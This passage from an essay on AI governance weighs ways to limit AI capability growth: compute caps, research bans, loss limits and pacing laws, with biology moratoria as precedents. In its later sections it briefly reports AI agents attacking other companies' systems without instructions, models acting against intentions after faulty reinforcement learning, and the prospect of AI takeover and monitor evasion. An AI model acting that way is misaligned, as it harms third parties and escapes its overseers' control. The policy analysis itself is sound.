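| 1/4 | Both start, and each gains 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both start, and each loses 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Both start and each loses 1/2, or neither starts |

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears only in the middle row, when risks add up. If the damage is 3/2 and risks add up, each player does worse by starting, whatever the rival does, so neither needs a treaty.

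The bottom right corner is the most troubling. A player who expects the rival to hold back should hold back too, but if the rival is going to start, the danger exists anyway and the player may as well have the benefits. Conitzer compares this to two people who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is lighting candles, the other can't save the house by refraining. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone, and Conitzer thinks they could only end up in this situation by habit, having started with candles too small to do any harm.

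Conitzer admits nobody knows *r*. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the AI would not use space probes to take over most of the universe. He concluded that the participants were imagining quite different outcomes. Real projects also have no single button, but governments could create something like one by agreeing on a clear limit.

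His players choose only once, whereas a real rival could start a project, stop it and deny that it ever existed. A rival that secretly ran the month of research described above would multiply its *A* by 2.7 and keep that advantage after stopping. The other player would then have a reason to catch up before agreeing to anything. To keep both players holding back, inspectors would therefore need to catch a secret project while it is running, because shutting it down afterwards wouldn't restore the position the players had agreed to keep.

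## Why irreversible does not mean inevitable

A secret month of research would upset an agreement because its results would last. But somebody has to do the research first, and the fact that nobody can undo a discovery doesn't mean that somebody will make it. Breaking a vase, for example, is irreversible but easy to avoid. People often confuse irreversibility with inevitability when they say that nobody can stop progress.

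The two claims also support opposite policies. If a dangerous training method is certain to arrive, governments should spend their effort on adapting, for instance by strengthening defences against the people who will use it. If the method would be permanent but might never arrive, or arrive much later, they should be careful beforehand, because they can't undo it afterwards. Step 6 of the argument, that governments must act before the discoveries arrive, makes sense only if they can affect whether or when the discoveries arrive.

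### The completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful version of the inevitability claim, which Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

He reasons that even if people neglect a technology, the rest of science will keep improving instruments and general understanding. Eventually even a tiny effort will be enough to develop the neglected technology, or a different one will provide the same capability. Automated research makes this more plausible for AI methods than for most technologies, because a tiny effort achieves more when a model does the work.

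Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though they continued other research. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence is hoping for the second possibility.

The conjecture includes no dates, so a government could accept it and still want to delay AI by thirty years. Bostrom writes that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. He adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suspects that people in AI safety often treat any delay short of a permanent one as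 worthless, and she calls this a bad mental habit.

One country alone would find it hard to meet the condition that development cease. In a shorter article with the same title, Bostrom points out that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He thinks a world with a single highest authority could avoid this because it would have no outside competitor. That remedy is drastic, and the objections to restraint include the worry about who would hold such power.

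### Technologies that people have left alone

Grace's main argument against inevitability is that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most possible machines are useless, so nobody builds them. She argues that AI that would probably destroy its makers is also useless to them, so no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. Developers might still build it by mistake, or because they would become famous well before the harm occurred. She acknowledges both possibilities, which are what most people who fear AI worry about.

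She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without opposition, useful work can be delayed for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

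Grace says she is guessing about the economic value of her examples. Many of them also concern the use of a technology that people already understood. Italy, for instance, banned the use of nuclear power, which is consistent with the six-step argument.

Limiting a technology's use can also slow discovery, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition from about 1970 reduced the number of new plants and the chances to try out designs. Scientists and campaigners effectively prevented even research into geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, although AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that.

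Those sums exaggerate how tempting the technologies were, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because no company could have collected most of the value. An AI company, by contrast, can charge for every use of its model. The geoengineering taboo was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold in two years.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they seldom hear about technologies that nobody built, and tend to assume that those they do hear about would never have worked. He notes that states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Some of his cases are weaker.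 For example, he cites the Tokugawa firearms ban, but Japanese smiths never stopped making guns.

Maas doesn't expect AI to be easy to give up. States and companies found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop with no profit along the way, belonged to a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. Several companies are developing AI, and they have profitable products at every stage of development.

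### Three pauses in biology

Biologists have tried to hold back research itself, so their record is a closer test. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to halt two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. *Trust in Science* describes the first kind as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the second as doing the same with DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses.

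The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The conference replaced most of the pause with the principle that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. By 1982, an American company was selling human insulin made by bacteria.

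Asilomar therefore delayed some experiments and made others more careful, but it didn't permanently prevent a discovery, and its organisers weren't trying to. Such efforts are also unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases resembling AI in which private actors restrained themselves with little government involvement. Private actors were more likely to try when the field was small, the danger was obvious and the government seemed ready to step in. About 140 people attended Asilomar, and AI research has far too many people to gather in the same way. However, governments now look much readier to intervene than they did a few years ago.

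The US government imposed the second pause. In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and published their methods the following year. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government announced in October 2014 that it would stop funding *gain-of-function* experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It halted about twenty projects and later let about half continue. In December 2017, it lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals one by one.

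For more than three years, the US government held back a line of research by withholding money. It couldn't do the same to research that other countries or private donors paid for, and it couldn't recall the ferret papers. The pause ended, but in May 2025 a presidential order again halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government would need laws to hold back their research, whereas a funding decision was enough in biology.

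The third case, heritable genome editing, means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and accurate tool for cutting DNA. *Trust in Science* notes that scientists took largely the same steps as before Asilomar, holding informal discussions, publishing an appeal and then convening a conference. Berg was among those who in 2015 urged colleagues not to attempt heritable editing in patients. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

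A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable genome editing, and none explicitly allowed it. Grace finds this restraint notable because countries arrived at it without an explicit agreement, even though each might have gained an advantage by going ahead. But CRISPR itself kept improving. Doctors now use it to treat sickle-cell disease with edits that patients' children won't inherit, and some of what they learn would also help someone edit embryos. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, so commercial pressure may be growing.

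| Research | Length of the restraint | Cost of doing the work | Visibility of a breach | Profit from going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | About seven months, then safety conditions | Low | Low until publication | Small at first, large within a decade |
| Gain-of-function | Three years and two months, for US federal funding | Moderate, because it needs a secure laboratory | Low outside the laboratory | Very small |
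| Heritable editing | Since 2015, with one known offender | Low | Low until somebody reveals it | Modest so far |
| Frontier AI | A few weeks, by individual companies | Very high for a large training run | High for a data centre, low for a new method | Very large, and immediate |

AI looks easier to restrain than biology on cost and visibility, provided that developers still need large data centres. Nobody can train a frontier model with the equipment of a fertility clinic. But AI Impacts points out that an inspector may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. It also warns that restraint as effective as that on nuclear power might not be enough for AI, because a single AI system might endanger everyone, whereas nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants.

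The table omits another difference, which is that Berg's group could name the experiments they wanted to stop, while a rule against dangerous algorithmic research has to describe discoveries nobody has made yet. Most of the work leading to those discoveries looks like ordinary attempts to save money on training.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why irreversible decisions deserve extra care. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. The owner can wait a year and still build, but can't restore the wilderness after building. When people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has an additional benefit, called option value, because they can act on what they learn. A planner who ignores option value will build too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

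The same reasoning applies to a discovery. Suppose that one is worth 10 if it is safe and costs 40 if it isn't, and that it has an 85 percent chance of being safe. Researchers who go ahead at once can expect

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5

They could instead wait, at a cost of 2, and find out which it is. They would then go ahead only if it was safe, and could expect

0.85 × 10 − 2 = 6.5

| Situation | Go ahead now | Wait |
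|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome is permanent, and waiting reveals the danger | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| People can undo a bad outcome for a total loss of 8, and waiting reveals the danger | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| A bad outcome is permanent, and waiting reveals nothing | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The middle row resembles most consumer software, which companies release and then fix as problems appear. That is sensible when problems are easy to fix. In the top row, waiting is better because it avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × 40, or 6, and gives up only 2. Even there, going ahead is better than never making the discovery, which is worth 0. Option value is therefore a reason to postpone a discovery until people know more about it, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban well.

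In practice, waiting would usually fall between the top and bottom rows. If tests would detect an unsafe discovery with probability *d* and never flag a safe one as unsafe, waiting is worth 0.5 + 6*d*, which is better than going ahead if *d* is above one-third.

The value of waiting also depends on how likely a rival is to go ahead. Suppose the tests are perfect, but with probability *q* a rival makes the discovery during the wait and uses it, and everybody shares the benefit or the harm. Waiting is then worth 6.5 − 6*q*, so it remains the better choice as long as *q* is below two-thirds.

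A realistic value of *d* for AI is harder to estimate. Developers learn a lot about a model's dangers by building and testing it, which they can't do while they wait. Tests on existing models might reveal little about a much stronger one. And if the discovery is a training method, the researchers who first test it also learn how it works, and they can't unlearn it however careful the experiment was.

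### What delay and control can make permanent

Waiting a year can leave Arrow and Fisher's wilderness intact, but some people who need a new medicine will die during the wait. Biologists raised this objection before Berg's letter. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would delay the control of cancer and told colleagues that "it behooves us to accept some risk", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. AI Impacts estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives.

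Carlsmith discusses a 2026 paper in which Bostrom applies the objection to superintelligence. If a safe superintelligence could greatly lengthen people's lives, everyone who dies during a delay loses that chance. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and finds that they should generally accept a delay of a few years at most. That can hold even if the danger starts at 99 percent, because the acceptable delay depends on how fast the danger falls with each year of waiting.

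Carlsmith thinks the paper omits too much by ignoring future generations and overstates the yearly risk of death. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He puts the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation at 0.1 percent. On these figures, another year of delay must lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He expects researchers to manage that easily for several years, though maybe not for decades. He also disagrees with advocates who would keep a ban until AI is proved safe, because the deaths and non-AI risks continue each year while the remaining danger from AI shrinks.

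In the worked example, the deaths increase the harm from waiting. If that harm is more than 6, going ahead is better, however good the tests are.

Another objection is that nobody can undo safety research either. If somebody finds a reliable way to check whether a model is deceiving its developers, that method will also outlast any one company or data centre. Bostrom's conjecture leaves the order of discoveries open, and their permanence is a reason to influence that order by paying researchers to work on defences first. Grace includes this among her ways to slow dangerous AI.

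Defensive ideas are at a disadvantage, though, because lasting doesn't ensure that they spread. One reckless group can do harm with a dangerous method, but a safety method may not protect people until every developer of powerful models adopts it. Research also doesn't divide neatly into the two kinds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones, owes much to researchers who wanted safer AI. It also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which helped start the current race.

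Controls on research can also be hard to remove. AI Impacts observes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they have good reason to keep saying no. Even if a government repeals its rules, builders will at first lack the experience they would have gained without them. Regulation has made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, partly because builders have lost decades of practice.

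Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. To be highly confident that no one was secretly doing algorithmic research, governments would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself". An international body might also have to see a country's best methods before it could judge whether that country's next model was safe. If the body's staff passed those methods on, the country's rivals would permanently gain discoveries that the agreement was meant to contain.

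Most controls are still easier to undo than a discovery. The NIH relaxed its DNA rules, and the US government has both lifted and restored its limits on virus research. The exception would be controls held by an authority with the most powerful AI and no competitors, because nobody could make it give them up. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and writing expiry dates into the rules, but these measures would help only while someone could enforce them.

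### Points of no return

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can see where the points of no return are. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could start producing dangerous successors by itself. Before training a model, its developer doesn't know what it will be able to do. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had crossed a threshold.

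Suppose, for example, that the last chance to bring hidden chips under control is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years. A government that waits three years for clearer evidence has a 30 percent chance of missing it. The government also wouldn't know whether it had missed its chance, so it might keep negotiating over a measure that could no longer work.

However, uncertainty doesn't determine how much precaution is justified, because the unknown threshold might be decades away or already behind us. Barnett proposes starting with measures he considers fairly cheap, most of which would help governments learn where the chips are and what the models can do. Winter and Bullock take a similar position in *Radical Optionality*, and hope to show that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should find the case for keeping options open "overwhelmingly strong".

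Preserving the option has drawbacks too. For example, Barnett would keep advanced chipmaking concentrated in a few places, so other countries would have to go without an industry they want. More fundamentally, tracking chips does not slow algorithmic progress, so the option that his less demanding measures preserve loses value every year. To stop that loss, he would need the more demanding measures, including restrictions on research.

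### Carlsmith on whether to try

Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, and he supports serious efforts at restraint. He answers the claim that a race is inevitable with an example that uses two countries and invented numbers. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush therefore has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and few governments would accept that in exchange for winning.

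As in Conitzer's example of the shared house, both outcomes are stable, so what each country believes about the other can determine which one they get. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on the general point that technology may not drive history, but it matters that influential people believe it does. But Carlsmith admits that a country that saw no danger in AI, or that cared mainly about winning, would race whatever it expected from others.

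He is fairly optimistic that a determined government could restrain AI research inside its own borders, since governments already outlaw some research on biological and chemical weapons. He is much less confident about rival states. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned it, and a programme to improve algorithms would be easier to hide.

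For that reason, Carlsmith doubts that an international pause could last for decades. But he thinks a large group of countries could use controls on computing to keep anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, if they tightened the limits as methods improved. He wants researchers to use that time to make AI safe, with help from AI systems, and opposes giving up such work to campaign only for a ban. He expects the first few years to be the most useful, because researchers would begin with the easiest safety problems.

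## Proposals to limit capability growth and how each deals with ideas

The few years of restraint that Carlsmith hopes for would need a written rule, with compliance that inspectors could check. Existing proposals would limit the size of training runs, research, the strength of finished models or the speed at which models improve. Under most of them, researchers would keep making discoveries, but the proposals differ in whether developers could use those discoveries at once or would save them until the limit ended.

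### Caps on training compute

A compute cap sets an upper limit on the operations in one training run, or on the number of chips in one cluster. Inspectors can check compliance without understanding the model. If they know how many chips a data centre has and how long the chips ran, they can work out the most operations it could have performed. A company could therefore pass an inspection without revealing its methods, which would help if the inspectors came from a rival state.

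As compute efficiency rises, a fixed cap on training compute allows stronger models every year, and the government has to either accept this or lower the cap. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties but not a ban. The European Commission can change this threshold as algorithms improve.

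Lowering a cap restricts more people. The table shows the cost of the largest legal run at different caps, assuming an H100 operates at 40 percent of its top speed and rents for $2 an hour.

| Cap (operations) | H100-hours for the largest legal run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 |

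If efficiency triples every year, a cap that starts at 10^26 operations has to fall to 10^24 in just over four years to keep legal models from improving. Inspectors would at first only need to watch companies that can spend $140 million on a single run, but by the end they would also have to watch start-ups and universities. A cap that low would also affect models that few people worry about, such as ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins that took about 10^24 operations to train. A government could exempt such models, but inspectors would then have to confirm that runs described as protein research really were.

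A cap on the size of each training run doesn't limit how many smaller runs a company does, so its researchers can keep experimenting. If the cap is fixed, they can use most of their discoveries in the next model that complies with it.

### Overhang

When a limit ends, developers may have unused capacity for quick gains, called an overhang. In one simple model of what would happen next, capabilities resume growing at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause sets AI back two years permanently. In a second, capabilities jump to where they would have been without the pause. Which model is right depends on what people kept accumulating during the pause.

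Suppose the compute in the largest training runs normally grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A government then caps training runs at their current size for two years. If effective compute starts at 1, it would have reached 225 without the cap.

| What continues during the cap | Effective compute just before the cap ends | Effective compute soon afterwards | Jump |
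|---|---|---|---|
| Neither research nor chip-buying | 1 | 1 | None |
| Research only | 9 | 9 | None |
| Chip-buying only | 1 | 25 | 25-fold |
| Both | 9 | 225 | 25-fold |

The first row is the delay model and the last is the catch-up model. In the last row, the industry would make 14 months' worth of normal progress almost at once. All of the jump comes from chips, because developers have already been using the new methods in their capped models. (Methods that help only above the cap would add to it.)

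If the government lowered the cap to cancel out each gain in efficiency, legal models would stay at their starting level of 1 for the whole two years, and lifting the cap could release the full 225-fold increase. Tightening a cap therefore keeps capabilities down more effectively but makes the jump larger when the cap is lifted.

Several things would soften the jump. A large training run takes months, engineers would be out of practice at running one, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them. The government could also raise the cap gradually. Even the full jump would only bring AI to where it would have been without the cap, so overhang alone doesn't show that the cap was useless. The danger is that safety testers and regulators would have to deal with more than a year of progress in a few months. A cap could also leave more companies closely matched, which would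 make the race afterwards more intense.

Other technologies give mixed evidence. The height of the world's tallest building rose from 241 metres in 1913 to 381 metres in 1931, when the Empire State Building opened. The Depression and then the war left developers with little reason to build higher, and the record lasted until 1970. When builders resumed, they did not catch up with the earlier trend. The World Trade Center's north tower, which broke the record, was 417 metres tall, but at the earlier pace the record would have reached about 680 metres by then.

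The land speed record caught up with its earlier trend after a long stall. It rose from 204 miles an hour in 1927 to 394 in 1947, then hardly moved for 16 years. Craig Breedlove passed it in 1963 in a jet-powered car and reached 601 miles an hour in 1965, slightly above the earlier trend. Aircraft engineers had improved jet engines in the meantime, and car builders could use them.

AI under a compute cap would probably behave more like the cars. Companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, and researchers would keep improving smaller models. If gw is right about OpenAI's stalled pretraining, the company has already gone through something similar by accident.

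### A treaty that restricts research

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced it. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23, and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a registered site that inspectors can monitor.

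The limit on clusters makes the limit on runs much harder to break in secret. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But if efficiency tripled every year, after five years a one-year run on the same chips would achieve as much as a run of about 5 × 10^25 operations with the methods available when the treaty began. The treaty therefore also has to slow improvements in methods.

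The proposed treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training algorithms. It would also ban research that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on ways to train a model across many scattered chips. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations.

Critics can object that such a ban covers too much. A faster way to move data inside a chip, for example, speeds up weather forecasting as well as AI training. A ban on all such work would reach far into ordinary computer science, but if it covered only work meant for training AI, researchers could describe their projects as something else.

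A ban would also conflict with free inquiry, which has legal protection in some countries. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The government relaxed its rules before higher courts settled the question. A law against publishing training algorithms would face the same challenge, though its defenders could argue that the danger is much greater than with encryption.

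Enforcement may be the hardest part. A state that wanted to cheat could secretly employ a few dozen researchers and coach them for their interviews. It could also have AI systems do the research, which would leave fewer people to interview. The draft's supporters can reply that a secret programme would still need chips for its experiments, which the other half of the treaty controls. They can also point out that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. If it cut annual efficiency growth from 3-fold to 1.3-fold, the sixteen chips would become about 4 times as effective over five years instead of 243 times.

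This is the only major proposal that would prevent most discoveries, so it would leave fewer unused discoveries to apply when it ended. However, it lets monitored data centres keep running existing AI, so its members would probably continue accumulating chips. Any state that had cheated would also have methods that nobody else knew.

### Moving chips away from research

A milder way to slow discovery is to give researchers less compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The companies would then agree to cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In one example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 percent, raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent, and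 devotes more to safety research.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. That seems plausible under the square-root formula for research speed. A cut from 64 to 15 percent would make human-led research about 2.1 times slower, and research done entirely by AI systems about 3 times slower. But they think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

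The auditor would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. A company could get around the cap by training its models on its customers' conversations, so the plan counts that share of customer computing towards the cap. Safety research is harder to classify, because a team looking for a way to make models more honest may find one that also makes them more capable.

Under this plan, discoveries would arrive more slowly, but companies could use each one immediately. When the cap ended, the chips would already be installed and running, and a company could move them back to research within days.

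### Limits based on pretraining loss

A rule could also limit the model instead of the chips or the research. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, so the limits would have no fixed end date.

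Loss reflects the result of training, so a limit on it doesn't weaken when pretraining methods improve. A company with a method nine times as efficient would reach the limit with a ninth of the compute, but still couldn't pass it. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers limiting loss to limiting compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from compute efficiency. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster in 2026, so a limit set near today's frontier would take effect quickly.

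Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself named four difficulties. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, and they miss progress made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so it's also unclear how much room for improvement is left. Mowshowitz thinks the first difficulty can wait, because regulators could start by comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones.

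Kaplan welcomed the proposal but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in more detail. The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which account for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

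Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model, making its loss look worse without making it less useful. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every word with a Z in it, so its loss on ordinary English is infinite, however intelligent it is. An inspector would notice that, but might miss a subtler change. Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game the measure, though less easily than a rule that only requires them to write a convincing argument that their model is safe.

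The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones helped cause some recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore slow capability growth while making equally capable models more dangerous than they would otherwise be. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

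If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve their rate of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov points out that halving the rate could still be worthwhile, and may even be the right amount of slowing.

Meanwhile, researchers could test better pretraining methods in small runs and save them until the limit rose. As Lorica reports, Anthropic warned that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models, and Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. In the two-year example above, a loss limit would hold pretraining at an effective compute of 1. Lifting it could raise effective compute by up to 225-fold, compared with 25-fold for lifting a fixed compute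 cap. The actual increase after lifting the loss limit would be lower than 225-fold, because nobody could have tested the new methods in runs that passed the limit.

Pachocki's design partly answers this problem. A jump is less dangerous if researchers have learned to monitor the models that follow it, and developers could move from one limit to the next in small steps. But a milestone that researchers reached with today's models might not be enough for models trained with methods saved up over several years.

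Each company measures its own loss, and other companies presumably can't use OpenAI's private test text. For a common limit to work, an outside body would need to hold secret test texts and have enough access to check that companies hadn't deliberately spoiled their scores.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed giving outsiders that kind of access. Evaluators from organisations such as METR would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. They would report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and has since begun doing it. As a next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek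 whatever agreement with authoritarian ones they could verify.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it helps to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems without instructions. He thinks a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Today's models are much more useful to study, and he believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

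He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Discoveries would keep accumulating, and companies would use them after taking time to make each model safe.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb AI's role in designing better AI. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely.

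A speed limit would allow some progress while it was in force, so ending it would cause a smaller jump than ending a complete halt. Suppose that companies could raise effective compute 15-fold a year and the law allowed 5-fold. After two years, legal models would have reached 25 times the starting level, and the companies could have reached 225 times. Ending the limit would then allow at most a 9-fold jump, which is about ten months of normal progress, compared with two years' worth after a complete halt.

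The speed would be hard to measure, since even METR's investigation at Anthropic left a wide range of plausible figures. A company close to the limit would prefer the analysis that gave the lowest figure. Permanent evaluators could track changes in compute efficiency, which no outsider can do now, but they would also learn the company's most valuable methods.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

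Competition law complicates Amodei's second step, because companies that agree among themselves to slow down may look like a cartel. He says some useful forms of coordination will therefore need government support. The US government's main contribution so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord sets out four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and that the White House was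 considering whether to make it binding. Amodei says the accord also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

None of these commitments limits how capable a model may be or how quickly it may improve, so the accord by itself does not restrict algorithmic progress. It could still be a starting point for a limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has presented the loss proposal as something companies could agree on, and OpenAI links the proposal to the accord's promise to establish safety standards. External auditors could also check compliance with a future limit, if they had enough access and the limit had legal force.

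Members of Congress have gone further, though none of their proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, compares three. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the closest to Amodei's outline. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

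Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If efficiency tripled every year, it would rise about 5-fold in that time, and at twice the pace it would rise 27-fold. Rules about release leave a different gap, because a company waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act could still use its new model internally, including for research on the next one, unless the government also restricted internal use. The company could then accumulate discoveries while the public saw only the older model.

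### Who would set the pace

Someone has to choose a number for each of these rules, and so far the most detailed suggestions come from the companies the rules would apply to. Those companies have the data, but also an interest in the result. Rich companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than new competitors can. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, but a common, fixed limit on capability would probably erode the leader's advantage, since the leader would have to wait at the limit while its rivals caught up.

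Ordinary people have even less say. Depending on the speed chosen, they could lose their jobs or wait longer for new medicines, but they can't see the loss curves or attend the meetings. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and thinks slower progress would leave more time for public debate. That debate will help only if some public body can change the speed afterward. Elected politicians would have that power under legislation, but not under a promise between companies.

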